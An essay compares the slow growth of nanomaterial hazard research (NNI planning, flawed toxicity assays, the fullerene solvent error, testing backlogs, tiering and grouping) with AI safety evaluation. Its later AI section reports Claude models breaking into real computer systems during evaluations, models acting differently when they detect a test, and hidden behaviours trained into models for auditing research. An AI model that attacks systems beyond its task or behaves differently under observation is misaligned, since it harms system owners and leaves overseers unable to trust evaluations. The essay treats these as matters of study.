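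Some environmental and industry groups wanted the NNI to have its own budget and the power to direct agencies' research. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Panel Blasts Federal Nanotech Risk Research Strategy* also called for a fully funded plan run from the top. GAO doubted this would work. More than 20 agencies had research money in their budgets, and moving the nanotechnology share into one of them would be difficult. Central direction also departed from how the government had usually set research priorities. Officials told GAO that the existing system made good use of specialists, with NIH shaping health priorities and the National Institute of Standards and Technology shaping measurement priorities.

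GAO and the National Research Council could both be right, because they mostly judged different things. GAO examined whether agencies worked together, while the National Research Council examined whether that cooperation had produced a plan. GAO relied partly on officials' satisfaction with their own meetings, and it did not assess the finished strategy because it completed its audit the month the strategy came out.

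Some improvements were possible without central control of the money. In 2005 the British government responded to the Royal Society's report with 19 research objectives. An outside advisory council reviewed the government's progress two years later, and the government then published a revised plan. The National Research Council did not judge the quality of the British research, but the process shows that a government can set objectives and invite independent review without first reorganising its research budgets. The NNI lacked the authority to promise money, but that does not explain why it set no clear goals.

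### Promoting and overseeing the same technology

The NNI's two aims, American competitiveness and safe development, could conflict. In 2008 Hansen, Maynard and colleagues compared nanotechnology with 12 lessons that the European Environment Agency had drawn from earlier hazards, including ozone-damaging chemicals and PCBs. They concluded that nanotechnology had made a good start, but that many of the government bodies responsible for promoting it also had to regulate it. They also thought research strategies were too weak to answer critical safety questions.

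This criticism applies better to the NNI as a whole than to each agency in it. NSF funded nanotechnology but did not regulate products, and the FDA, which did, had no dedicated research budget. The EPA both funded research and regulated, but it spent 82 per cent of its nanotechnology research money on EHS work in 2006, so it did little to promote the technology. The conflict arose when all these agencies had to agree on one set of priorities, and most of the money belonged to agencies mainly interested in developing the technology.

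The National Research Council committee pointed to nuclear power as a precedent. The Atomic Energy Commission had both developed and regulated it until 1974, when Congress created a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The committee wanted a similar separation of responsibility for nanotechnology, although it rejected the idea that risk research had to compete with development. It mentioned, as an interim step, a bill to make someone within the National Nanotechnology Initiative accountable for environmental, health, and safety research. The House passed the bill in 2008, but it never became law.

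### What improved

In 2006 Maynard and 13 other scientists had proposed five "grand challenges" for the safe handling of nanotechnology, separate from the nine categories of the same name that the NNI had used for its own research. They asked for:

- instruments to measure exposure to nanomaterials in air and water
- methods for testing whether nanomaterials are toxic
- models to predict their effects on people and the environment
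- ways to assess their effects over a product's whole life
- strategic programmes to carry out the research

Maynard and Robert Aitken assessed the results ten years later. According to Warheit's summary in *Hazard and risk assessment strategies for nanoparticle exposures* (2018), they found that large research programmes had begun in the United States and Europe, and that scientists had published many studies of toxicity and product life cycles, but that there had been little progress on exposure instruments or predictive models. Maynard, Aitken and Warheit had all helped to write the original challenges, so the assessment was not independent. It also measured success partly by the number of publications.

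Progress was probably uneven because a university laboratory can complete a toxicity study with one grant and publish the result, while a reliable exposure monitor needs engineers, years of testing and a manufacturer willing to sell it. The monitor is therefore more likely to need a funder who wants that particular device.

The NNI's planning also improved. It consulted researchers, companies, consumers and environmental groups before publishing a new strategy in 2011, which it says addressed criticisms from the 2009 review. The strategy had six research areas, including a new one for data and modelling. It divided the work into 26 needs and 120 sub-needs, a longer list than the original 75. The NNI reported on progress in 2014 and 2017.

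The National Research Council published its own research strategy in 2012. Its committee objected that the NNI still had no management or budgetary authority over EHS research and had conflicting roles, since it both promoted nanotechnology and dealt with its risks. In 2013 the committee graded progress green, yellow or red and found it uneven. GAO had praised the coordination in 2008, but it gave its 2012 report the subtitle *Improved Performance Information Needed for Environmental, Health, and Safety Research*.

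The current strategy dates from December 2024, 13 years after the one it updates. Staff from 13 agencies worked on the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Environmental, Health, and Safety Research Strategy* (2024), with a public meeting and two rounds of written comments. The new strategy reviews what researchers have learned in each of the six areas, which the 2008 strategy did not do. Scientists now have better tools for detecting and measuring nanomaterials, but they still know too little about the altered materials that people encounter, or about long-term exposure at realistic levels. It calls for research on these gaps, new uses of nanotechnology and other nanoscale contaminants.

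The NNI now has a vision, a review of the science and a record of revising its plans, but it still has little control over resources or results. In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, and the 2024 strategy gave the working group no power to prevent the closure. In 2026 the programme was still running, though with a smaller budget request.

### Applying the nine elements to AI

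In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included researchers from competing AI companies and from both the United States and China. The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, divides the work into three areas: building trustworthy AI, assessing its risks, and monitoring and controlling it after release.

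The Singapore Consensus has two of the nine elements. Its purpose is clear, and it builds on an evaluation of the science, the International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 governments backed. In this respect it started better than the NNI's 2008 strategy.

It partly meets two more. It identifies many research problems, but most are closer to the NNI's needs than to goals. For example, better interpretability is a need, while a goal would be a method that, by a certain date, could find most of the hidden behaviours that testers had deliberately trained into a frontier model. The document also partly covers mechanisms by looking for subjects on which rival companies and countries would benefit from working together, but it does not assign the work to anyone.

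The Singapore Consensus lacks the other five elements. It has no dated road map, no milestones for measuring progress, no fixed procedure for revision and no estimate of the money and computing power required, and nobody is accountable if the research is not done. The Consensus resembles the NNI's 2006 list more than a strategy, although a conference of volunteers could hardly have promised more.

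Enforcement would also be harder than it was for the NNI. The American agencies all answered to one president and one Congress, either of which could have ordered them to fill the gaps. The companies and governments represented in Singapore have no common authority above them. Each government can make the priorities a condition of its research grants, but much of the work requires access to frontier models that companies control. Regulators can require companies to test those models, as the European Union's AI Act does for the most capable ones. This gives companies a reason to improve their tests, but it does not oblige them to fund research that would mainly help their competitors or the public.

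AI companies have a stronger conflict of interest than the NNI, because they plan much of the safety research on products they are trying to sell. Separating promotion from oversight within government, as Congress did with nuclear power, would not remove the companies' conflict. Governments would also have to fund researchers outside the companies and ensure they have access to the models.

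## Why the hazards are hard to measure

More money and better planning would have shortened the research lag for nanomaterials but could not have produced quick answers, because toxicologists did not yet have tests they could trust. In April 2006, 26 scientists from government, universities, companies and non-profit groups met in Washington to work out how to identify hazardous nanoparticles. Balbus, Maynard and colleagues (2007) wrote in *Meeting Report* that scientists had no adequate way to characterise particles inside living tissue, no validated set of cell tests, and too little data to predict a particle's toxicity from its properties.

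Most of the group wanted traditional animal tests on the materials people already encountered, while other researchers developed faster methods for the rest. Money could pay for both, and for many tests at once. But laboratories can't rely on a new method until someone has compared its results with those of an established one, and some established animal tests take months.

Older data were little help in assessing new nanomaterials. *The potential risks of nanomaterials* (Borm, Robbins and colleagues, 2006) found that most experiments had used a few powders that the chemical industry had made for decades, such as carbon black, titanium dioxide, iron oxides and amorphous silica. It concluded that researchers could not extrapolate from those results to other nanomaterials.

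To test a nanomaterial, researchers characterise the sample, disperse it, choose a measure of dose, expose cells or animals, and read the result. A mistake at any step can make a harmless material look toxic or hide a real hazard.

### Characterising and dispersing the sample

Researchers first need to find out exactly what material they are testing. The Washington group wanted them to measure the particles' size, range of sizes, shape, surface area, reactivity and impurities. Without these measurements, two laboratories that get different results cannot tell whether they tested the same material.

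Impurities can be the real cause of a toxic effect. Manufacturers often grow carbon nanotubes on particles of a metal such as iron or nickel, and some of the metal stays in the product. If a sample of nanotubes kills cells, the metal may be the cause. Nanoparticles can also pick up endotoxin, a bacterial substance that provokes an immune response by itself.

The particles may also change after researchers measure them, because nanoparticles clump together quickly at high concentrations. A clump 1 micrometre wide could hold roughly 80,000 spheres 20 nanometres wide, if they fit together like marbles in a jar. The clump is too big to count as a nanoparticle, even though it is made entirely of nanoparticles. The Washington group could not say whether clumps are as toxic as separate particles, or whether they break up again inside the body. Proteins and body fluids also affect clumping, so the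 group recommended characterising the particles again where they enter the body and in the organs they reach.

Tests on cells take place in liquid, and many nanomaterials do not mix with water. Researchers therefore add proteins, fats or detergent-like chemicals and break up the clumps with ultrasound. In *Don't sweat the small stuff* (Fadeel and Sayre, 2023), the toxicologist Bengt Fadeel asks whether such a test measures the nanomaterial's own hazard or overlooks what is distinctive about it. Factory workers may inhale untreated clumps. But if researchers test the clumps untreated, most of the material may never touch a cell.

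### Choosing a measure of dose

Toxicologists usually measure a dose by its mass, for example in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. This works well for a dissolved chemical, because twice the mass contains twice as many molecules. But the same mass of particles can differ greatly in surface area and in the number of particles, depending on their size.

A mass *m* of identical solid spheres of diameter *d* and density *ρ* has a total surface area of 6*m*/(*ρd*) and contains 6*m*/(π*ρd*³) spheres. The table compares one microgram of each of two powders, both with a density of 4 grams per cubic centimetre, close to that of titanium dioxide.

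| Measure | Spheres 1 micrometre wide | Spheres 20 nanometres wide | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1 microgram | 1 microgram | 1 |
| Surface area | 1.5 square millimetres | 75 square millimetres | 50 |
| Number of spheres | About 480,000 | About 60 billion | 125,000 |

The large spheres are 50 times as wide as the small ones, so the same mass of small spheres has 50 times the surface area and contains 50³, or 125,000, times as many spheres.

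Suppose that 10 micrograms of the large spheres inflame a rat's lungs as much as 1 microgram of the small ones. By mass, the small spheres are 10 times as toxic. But the 10 micrograms of large spheres have only 15 square millimetres of surface, compared with 75 for the 1 microgram of small ones, so by surface area the large spheres are 5 times as toxic. By number, the large spheres are 12,500 times as toxic. All three figures describe the same experiment and the same damage to the rats.

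The best measure depends on how the material does harm. If chemical reactions on the particles' surface damage cells, surface area should predict the damage better than mass. If the particles dissolve and release a toxic metal, the mass of metal released matters more. In 2006, toxicologists often did not know which of these was happening, and the Washington group concluded that they still had to determine the best measures.

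A workplace safety limit set in milligrams per cubic metre of air allows 125,000 times as many of the small spheres as of the large ones. If a study reported only mass, nobody can later work out the dose by other measures without knowing the particles' size and shape and how much they clumped.

The dose researchers administer may also differ from the dose that reaches the cells. In a dish, large clumps sink onto the cells while small particles can stay suspended above them. In an animal, particles in the blood may pass through an organ without staying there. *Analysis of Nanomaterials on Biological and Environmental Systems* (Reagen and Zhao, 2022) recommends dissolving tissue samples and measuring the metal in them, but this does not work for polymer particles. Concentrations in the environment are often only billionths of a gram per litre, near the limits of what instruments can measure.

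### Exposing cells or animals

Cell tests are faster than animal tests, but the two sometimes disagree. Warheit describes a European project, ENPRA, that tested 10 commercial nanomaterials on cells from several organs and then checked the findings in mice. Some results matched, but the researchers put the particles directly into the mice's windpipes and examined the animals only 24 hours later. Workers inhale particles gradually, sometimes for years, and lung scarring can take weeks or months to develop.

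In another European project, MARINA, nine laboratories tested six nanomaterials on 12 types of cell culture. They ranked two forms of zinc oxide as the most hazardous, followed by two of silica and two of titanium dioxide. Such a ranking can help researchers decide what to test next, but it doesn't show how much zinc oxide a worker can safely inhale.

The results of animal tests also depend on what researchers look for. In a study that Reagen and Zhao describe, Kim and colleagues exposed rats for 28 days to air containing 0.257, 1.439 or 4.253 milligrams of multi-walled carbon nanotubes per cubic metre. The lowest concentration caused no inflammation or damage to the lung cells. Rats exposed to the higher two developed small masses of inflamed tissue filled with nanotubes, which were still there 28 days after exposure ended. The animals' organs did not change significantly in weight, so a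 study that had only weighed them would have missed the damage. Similar studies with other multi-walled nanotubes gave very different results.

### When the material interferes with the test

A common cell test, the MTT assay, uses a yellow dye that living cells turn into purple crystals. Researchers dissolve the crystals and measure the colour. Less purple normally means fewer cells are alive and active. A nanomaterial can distort the result without harming the cells, for example by absorbing light or binding to the dye.

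In 2006 Jörg Wörle-Knirsch, Karsten Pulskamp and Harald Krug showed that single-walled carbon nanotubes can interfere with the MTT assay. After 24 hours, the nanotubes appeared to have reduced the viability of human lung cells by about half. A similar test with a different dye, WST-1, showed no toxicity, and neither did several other methods. The nanotubes appeared to bind to the purple crystals that form in the MTT assay and keep them from dissolving. WST-1 avoids this problem because it produces a colour that dissolves in water. Earlier studies that relied on MTT alone might therefore have reported cell deaths that did not occur.

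Cell tests can also miss real effects. Reagen and Zhao describe an experiment in which researchers exposed human and mouse cells to iron oxide, fullerenes and single-walled nanotubes. The human cells appeared more vulnerable in the MTT assay and in a test for reactive oxygen, which can damage cells. But when the researchers tracked the cells' behaviour over time with a gold electrode, they found that most of the mouse cells had stopped working normally, while the human cells had not. With only the first two tests, they could have wrongly concluded that the human cells were more badly affected.

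Using several tests reduces the risk of such errors only if the tests do not share a weakness. Ten more MTT assays on the same nanotubes would probably have repeated the false result.

### The fullerene experiments and their solvent

A solvent complicated one of the best-known early findings about nanomaterials, Eva Oberdörster's 2004 report of oxidative stress in the brains of largemouth bass. The water in that experiment contained 0.5 parts per million of fullerenes. Fullerenes barely dissolve in water, so to disperse them, researchers had dissolved them in an organic solvent, tetrahydrofuran, mixed the solution with water and then removed as much of the solvent as they could.

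In 2006 Oberdörster, Shiqian Zhu and Mary Haasch compared this method with stirring fullerenes into water for a long time. They exposed fathead minnows to 0.5 parts per million of each preparation. All the fish exposed to the solvent-prepared fullerenes died within 6 to 18 hours. Those exposed to the stirred fullerenes showed no obvious physical effects after 48 hours, though they had oxidative damage in their gills. In water fleas, 0.8 parts per million of the solvent-prepared fullerenes killed half the animals in 48 hours, while 35 parts per million of the stirred ones did not.

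The difference could have come from the solvent or from the shape and size of the clumps each method produced. Theodore Henry and colleagues separated these explanations in 2007 by exposing zebrafish larvae to fullerenes stirred into water, fullerenes prepared with the solvent, and water that had gone through the solvent procedure without any fullerenes. Only the two preparations made with the solvent reduced survival. The solvent-treated water also produced most of the same changes in gene activity as the solvent-prepared fullerenes, including changes in genes that control oxidative damage.

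The researchers found no tetrahydrofuran left in the water, but they found some of its breakdown products. One of these, gamma-butyrolactone, killed half the larvae in 72 hours at 47 parts per million. They concluded that it could explain the toxicity in their experiment and perhaps in earlier ones.

These results do not prove that the solvent caused all the damage in the bass, or that fullerenes are harmless. The minnows' gills are evidence that fullerenes can do harm. But the most alarming results probably came more from the preparation than from the fullerenes. The decisive comparison was cheap, since it needed only water that had gone through the same procedure, but no one published it for three years. A larger budget in 2004 could easily have paid for more experiments with the same solvent.

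### Repairing the test methods

Laboratories can find such errors more easily if they test identical samples. Most scientists at the 2006 Washington meeting wanted a standard set of nanoparticles that laboratories worldwide could use as benchmarks. They could not agree on a simple way to choose the particles because nobody knew, for instance, which carbon nanotube best represented the others. As a compromise, they proposed starting with materials similar to those already on sale, drawn from several categories.

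The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, tried something similar. It publishes guidelines for testing chemicals, and regulators in member countries must accept data from tests that follow them. In 2007 it began a programme in which governments and companies shared the work of testing a set of representative nanomaterials. According to Reagen and Zhao, the OECD had documented more than 780 studies by 2022.

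The programme had to use methods that researchers were still revising. Phil Sayre, a former EPA and FDA scientist who now advises companies, told Fadeel that the OECD should try again now that better tests exist. Since the programme began, the OECD has written new guidelines for measuring nanomaterials' properties and adapted older ones, including those for its 28-day and 90-day inhalation tests. The Malta Initiative, a partnership of governments, universities and companies that began in 2017, helps check and revise these guidelines.

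A material can be widely studied and still lack data that regulators can use. A report for the European Chemicals Agency found plenty of data on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, but Sayre understood that the EPA did not have enough acceptable data to set a level of concern for it. He thought this was most likely because the published studies did not follow OECD standards. University scientists often design experiments to explain how a material affects cells, while regulators need comparable results from prescribed tests. Fadeel suggested that universities should check whether the tests work and leave the routine testing to companies.

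In 2023 Sayre knew of only one published long-term inhalation study of carbon nanotubes that met OECD standards. Regulators might not accept its results for other kinds of nanotubes, since some kinds can be more harmful than others. A 2008 mouse study suggested that long, rigid nanotubes can be more harmful than short, tangled ones.

Twenty years after the Washington meeting, specialists were still proposing ways to obtain adequate data for basic regulatory requirements on carbon nanotubes. FoBiG's *New publications on fulfilling information requirements under REACH for MWCNTs* (2026) describes two journal articles on multi-walled carbon nanotubes and REACH, the EU regulation that requires companies to register chemicals and supply safety data. FoBiG, a German consultancy on hazardous substances, helped write both. One covers what happens to nanotubes in the environment, and the other covers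 using cell tests to find out whether they irritate eyes, cause skin allergies or damage genes.

### What an AI evaluation measures

To evaluate an AI model, testers choose tasks, write instructions, decide what tools the model can use and how long it can work, and score the results. The score shows how well the model did on those tasks under those conditions, but developers and regulators usually want to know what the model could do, or would tend to do, in situations nobody has tested.

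If a model succeeds at a dangerous task, the testers know it has that ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. The number of trials also limits what testers can learn about how a model tends to behave. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, it could still misbehave in up to about 0.3 per cent of uses, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. That would be about 3,000 times in a million uses. This estimate holds only if the trials resemble real use.

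A model may also do well on safety benchmarks because its company's training improved its scores without making it safer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that outsiders find it hard to tell when this has happened. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

Testers can also be wrong about the conditions of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during evaluations. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in transcripts that this search had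 missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

The configuration error changed what the results meant, as the solvent did in the fullerene experiments. The incidents show that the models could break into real systems, but they are not enough to establish whether the models would have attacked systems that the testers had described as real.

Tests can also become too easy. Once models complete nearly every task, a test can no longer show how much better one model is than another. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities models need for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

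### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. It covers misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

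A familiar problem in toxicology is that an instrument may not detect nanoparticles below a certain concentration, so a reading of zero does not show that the water is clean. Similarly, Anthropic's tests found little sign of severe misalignment, but METR doubted that the tests would have detected it. If the risk was low because the models were limited, that will be less reassuring as they improve.

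The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

METR had much more access for a second review, published in November, about the danger that AI could speed up its own development. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for this danger. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best tests of such abilities had become too easy for its models. Those tests could therefore no longer determine how close the models were to the threshold.

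### The dispute over neurons

Interpretability researchers try to avoid some of these problems by examining a model's internal workings, but they first have to decide what to examine. A language model contains many thousands of neurons, simple units that each combine numbers from earlier parts of the model into a new number. If every neuron had a recognisable function, auditors could look for the ones involved in dangerous behaviour.

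For years, many researchers thought they could not understand a model by studying its individual neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding because many responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated ones. Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied the results instead of the neurons.

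Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had worked on some of the early evidence for superposition, challenged this view in October 2026. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

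The two percentages come from different models, tools and criteria, so they do not show how much models have changed. Cammarata also acknowledged that the new figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* may respond weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Researchers may find several jobs if they count the weak responses, but will find only one if they ignore them.

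In November, a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supported the essay. In one experiment on a Qwen model, the researchers kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the relevant parts of each layer and switched off the rest. The model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent. This suggests that an auditor may need to examine only about 8 per cent of those neurons to explain most of what the model is doing at a given moment.

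A researcher or group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) objected in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this result came from one model, and repeated the measurement on 23, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5 per cent. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Larger models therefore look simpler when measured by the share of neurons they use, but more complicated when measured by the number. The number matters more to an auditor who has to examine the neurons one by one.

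In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered. This is good evidence that the field dismissed neurons too early. But Shone and Dunlap's companion study found that models spread individual facts across many neurons, so understanding each neuron would not necessarily mean understanding the whole model.

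### How far the likeness goes

AI researchers can adopt some of toxicology's experimental methods. The water that went through the solvent procedure without fullerenes was a control. Interpretability researchers can similarly test their method on a network with random internal settings, which has learned nothing. If the method seems to find equally clear concepts there, it is not a reliable guide to what a trained model has learned. The dispute over neurons also resembles the dose problem. Choosing between a share and a number changes which model looks simpler, just as choosing between mass and surface area can change which powder looks more toxic.

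Any laboratory with the right instrument can measure a powder's surface area, and toxicologists can look for more damage as the dose rises. AI evaluators have no equivalent of dose, since asking a model 10 times as many questions does not expose anyone to 10 times as much of it. Toxicologists can also agree that a scarred lung is an injury, whereas a bad score on a test of misalignment is only a sign that harm might follow.

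Some of toxicology's difficulties are smaller for AI. Two batches of carbon nanotubes may differ, but researchers who download the same open model have identical copies, and they can run many tests in a day without waiting for an animal to develop a disease. AI also adds a difficulty that nanotubes don't have, because a model may act differently when it detects a test. Anthropic lists this among the limits of its assessment.

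AI models also go out of date much faster than nanomaterials. The nanotubes that toxicologists tested in 2006 would have the same effects on a lung today, so the OECD's slow work on test methods can still be useful. AI companies replace their frontier models within months. Evaluators would need methods they can validate on one model and trust on the next, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's report suggest that evaluators do not have such methods yet.

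## Testing capacity and the stock of untested products

Better test methods alone would not have closed the research lag, because laboratories also had to apply them to the hundreds of nanomaterials already on sale. *The impact of toxicity testing costs on nanomaterial regulation* (Choi, Ramachandran and Kandlikar, 2009) gave the first estimate of how long this would take in the United States, which was 34 to 53 years for thorough testing. It put the cost of testing every existing nanomaterial at between $249 million and $1.18 billion.

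### Where the 53 years came from

The researchers gathered information on 329 US nanotechnology firms. A companion paper, Choi and Ramachandran's *Review of the OSHA Framework for Oversight of Occupational Environments* (2009), reports that 53 of these were publicly traded and 276 privately owned. Firms do not publish what they spend on nanomaterials or on investigating their hazards. The researchers therefore used hypothetical scenarios in which firms of different sizes spent different amounts, according to Nanowerk's *Calculating the costs of testing for nanotechnology risks* (2009). They took the price of each test from data prepared for REACH.

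Testing would cost $249 million if most nanomaterials were safe and needed only simple screening, and $1.18 billion if all of them needed long-term animal tests. Nobody could say which estimate was closer to the truth without doing much of the testing.

If a $1.18 billion programme takes 34 to 53 years, firms must be spending about $22 million to $35 million a year on hazard tests. At the same rate, the $249 million programme would take 7 to 11 years.

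Annual spending is the weakest of the assumptions, and the number of years depends directly on it. According to figures in the companion paper, US corporations spent about $2 billion on nanotechnology research and development in 2006, so the implied spending on hazard tests was between 1 and 2 per cent of that. If firms had spent 10 per cent, they could have paid for the thorough programme in six years. That is too optimistic, because more than half of corporate nanotechnology money worldwide went to electronics and information technology, and about 29 per cent went to manufacturing and materials. Ten per cent of the manufacturing and materials share would have been roughly $57 million a year in the United States, enough to finish in about 21 years. The 53-year estimate therefore depends at least as much on how little the researchers expected firms to spend as on how slow toxicology is.

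Other assumptions probably made the estimate too low. The companion paper's count of 265 nanomaterials comes from a database run by Nanowerk, a nanotechnology website. Nanowerk had identified 190 manufacturers, but only about two-thirds of them described their particles in enough detail for it to include them, so the true number was higher. Test prices for chemicals in general may also leave out the extra work of characterising and dispersing a nanomaterial. The calculation also assumes that laboratories could run every test that firms could afford.

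Test results also have to reach someone who can act on them. In American workplaces, that is mainly the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets legal exposure limits. Choi and Ramachandran found that OSHA had completed standards for only 31 toxic materials in 37 years, and just one in the last ten of those years. At that pace, OSHA would have taken centuries to set limits for all 265 nanomaterials, even if firms had tested them all at once.

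### Whether small firms could pay

US law left risk assessment to agencies that could not afford it, so Choi and colleagues considered whether industry could pay instead. According to Nanowerk's *Study suggests new regulations needed to govern nanotechnology risks* (2009), Kandlikar and his co-authors did not recommend full testing of everything, partly because they wanted to avoid crippling an industry dominated by start-ups.

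Legal Planet's *Getting Serious About Toxicity Testing* objects that the picture of a struggling small firm may be misleading, because large companies often contract their nanomaterial research out to smaller ones. The owner of one small firm supported mandatory testing because she could then write its cost into her contracts. Without a legal requirement, she had too little bargaining power to make her customers pay.

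This is one person's experience, and it does not reduce the total cost of testing. But it weakens the link between a small firm's research budget and the testing it could arrange, which Choi and colleagues' estimate of how long testing would take depends on. Legal Planet proposes that manufacturers normally pay for testing and pass the cost on to their customers. Where testing would seriously hold back a material of public value, the government could lend the money and recover it if the material made a profit.

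### When a backlog clears

Suppose there are *N* untested products, *a* new ones arrive each year, and laboratories can test *r* a year. After *t* years the number still untested is *N* + *at* − *rt*. This reaches zero when

*t* = *N* / (*r* − *a*).

The backlog stays constant if *r* equals *a* and grows if *r* is less than *a*. Choi and colleagues' estimate of 34 to 53 years covers only existing nanomaterials, so it corresponds to *a* = 0. They warned that the delays would lengthen as companies introduced new ones.

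This worked example uses the 265 nanomaterials in Nanowerk's database as *N* and about 16 a year as *a*. The second figure comes from the EPA (2015), which reported that companies had submitted over 160 nanoscale materials as new chemicals since January 2005 under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals. This rate is probably too low, because it leaves out nanoscale versions of substances already on the EPA's list of existing chemicals. It is also old, but the EPA's website still gives the total as "over 160", so we can't calculate a more recent rate from it.

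The EPA published a list of average test prices in May 2026. It drew up the list for pesticides, so the prices are only a rough guide to what nanomaterial tests would cost. The table assumes a budget of $35 million a year, which is the top of the range implied by Choi and colleagues' results and is not adjusted for inflation.

| Test given to every material | Price | Materials tested per year (*r*) | Time to clear the backlog |
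|---|---|---|---|
| Gene mutation in cultured mammal cells | $34,200 | 1,023 | 3 months |
| 90-day inhalation study in rats | $747,100 | 47 | 9 years |
| Long-term inhalation and cancer study for fibres | $5,281,100 | 7 | Never |

If the long-term study were used, the backlog would grow by about nine materials a year. Just keeping up with new materials would cost $84 million a year. The cell test is quick enough to use on every material, but it cannot show whether a material scars the lungs.

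When *r* is not far above *a*, a small change in the budget can greatly change the time needed to clear the backlog. If the budget fell from $35 million to $22 million, laboratories could run 29 of the 90-day studies a year instead of 47. New arrivals would take up 16 of them, leaving 13 for the backlog instead of 31. A 37 per cent cut would therefore more than double that time, from 9 years to 20.

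### Tiered testing

Choi and colleagues recommended tiered testing, in which every material gets a few cheap tests and only the suspicious ones go on to more expensive tests. *ITS-NANO*, a strategy for nanosafety research, describes a proposal for carbon nanotubes. Researchers would use computer models and cell tests to choose which nanotubes to test in short rodent experiments, then use those results to design 90-day studies.

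The saving depends on how many materials look suspicious. Suppose every material gets the $34,200 cell test, one in five also gets the 90-day study, and one in 20 also gets the long-term study. The average cost per material is

$34,200 + 0.2 × $747,100 + 0.05 × $5,281,100 ≈ $448,000.

A budget of $35 million would then cover 78 materials a year and clear the backlog in about four years. But if half the materials needed the 90-day study and a quarter needed the long-term one, the average cost would rise to $1.73 million. Laboratories could test only 20 a year, and clearing the backlog would take 62 years.

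Choi and colleagues estimated that a less stringent approach that still took the risks seriously would cut total costs by about 40 per cent, according to a passage quoted by Technology Law Source. If that saving applies to the $1.18 billion programme, the cost would fall to about $700 million. Testing would still take 20 to 32 years at the spending they assumed, so firms would have to spend more as well as test more selectively.

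Tiered testing also relies heavily on the first and cheapest test. A false alarm costs the price of the next test, but a dangerous material that the first test misses may never be tested again. If 27 of the 265 materials were dangerous and the first tier missed a fifth of them, about five would leave the queue with results suggesting they were safe. *Test strategy for assessing the risks of nanomaterials in the environment* therefore recommends that screening tests be short, easy to perform and about as sensitive as the standard tests. Such a test would be hard to find for nanomaterials, which can interfere with common cell tests.

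### Grouping similar materials

Grouping lets regulators use data on one nanomaterial to judge others like it, which is called read-across. While tiered testing increases *r*, grouping reduces both *N* and *a*, because a new material that fits an existing group may not need a long study of its own.

If the 265 nanomaterials fell into groups of five, laboratories could test one representative of each group, or 53 in all. New materials, grouped the same way, would add about three representatives a year. Laboratories could then finish the long-term fibre study on every representative in about 15 years with the same $35 million budget, which could never clear the backlog without grouping.

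Van Teunenbroek, Baker and Dijkzeul (2017), in *Towards a more effective and efficient governance and regulation of nanomaterials*, supported grouping partly because new nanomaterials reach the market much faster than companies can complete the long studies that REACH may require. Their recommendations came from two European research projects, and Baker worked for the industry's trade association. They also cautioned that each new generation of materials requires changes to test methods, information requirements and laws, which has taken at least 10 years for nanomaterials. Read-across is least useful for the newest materials, because they have no well-studied relatives.

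Regulators can also use groups to decide which materials to examine most closely. *Nanomaterial Categorization for Assessing Risk Potential To Facilitate Regulatory Decision-Making* proposes faster review for the categories that pose the least risk and closer scrutiny for those of high concern. It uses carbon nanotubes as its example. But if regulators treated all carbon nanotubes as one group and tested a short, tangled kind, they might wrongly clear the long, rigid kind, which can be more harmful.

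Regulators could avoid this mistake by grouping nanotubes by length and stiffness, but they would first need to know that those properties matter. Toxicologists learn this by testing many variants, which is the work grouping is meant to save. Regulators could reduce the risk of such mistakes by testing the member of each group they expect to be most harmful and spot-checking a few others.

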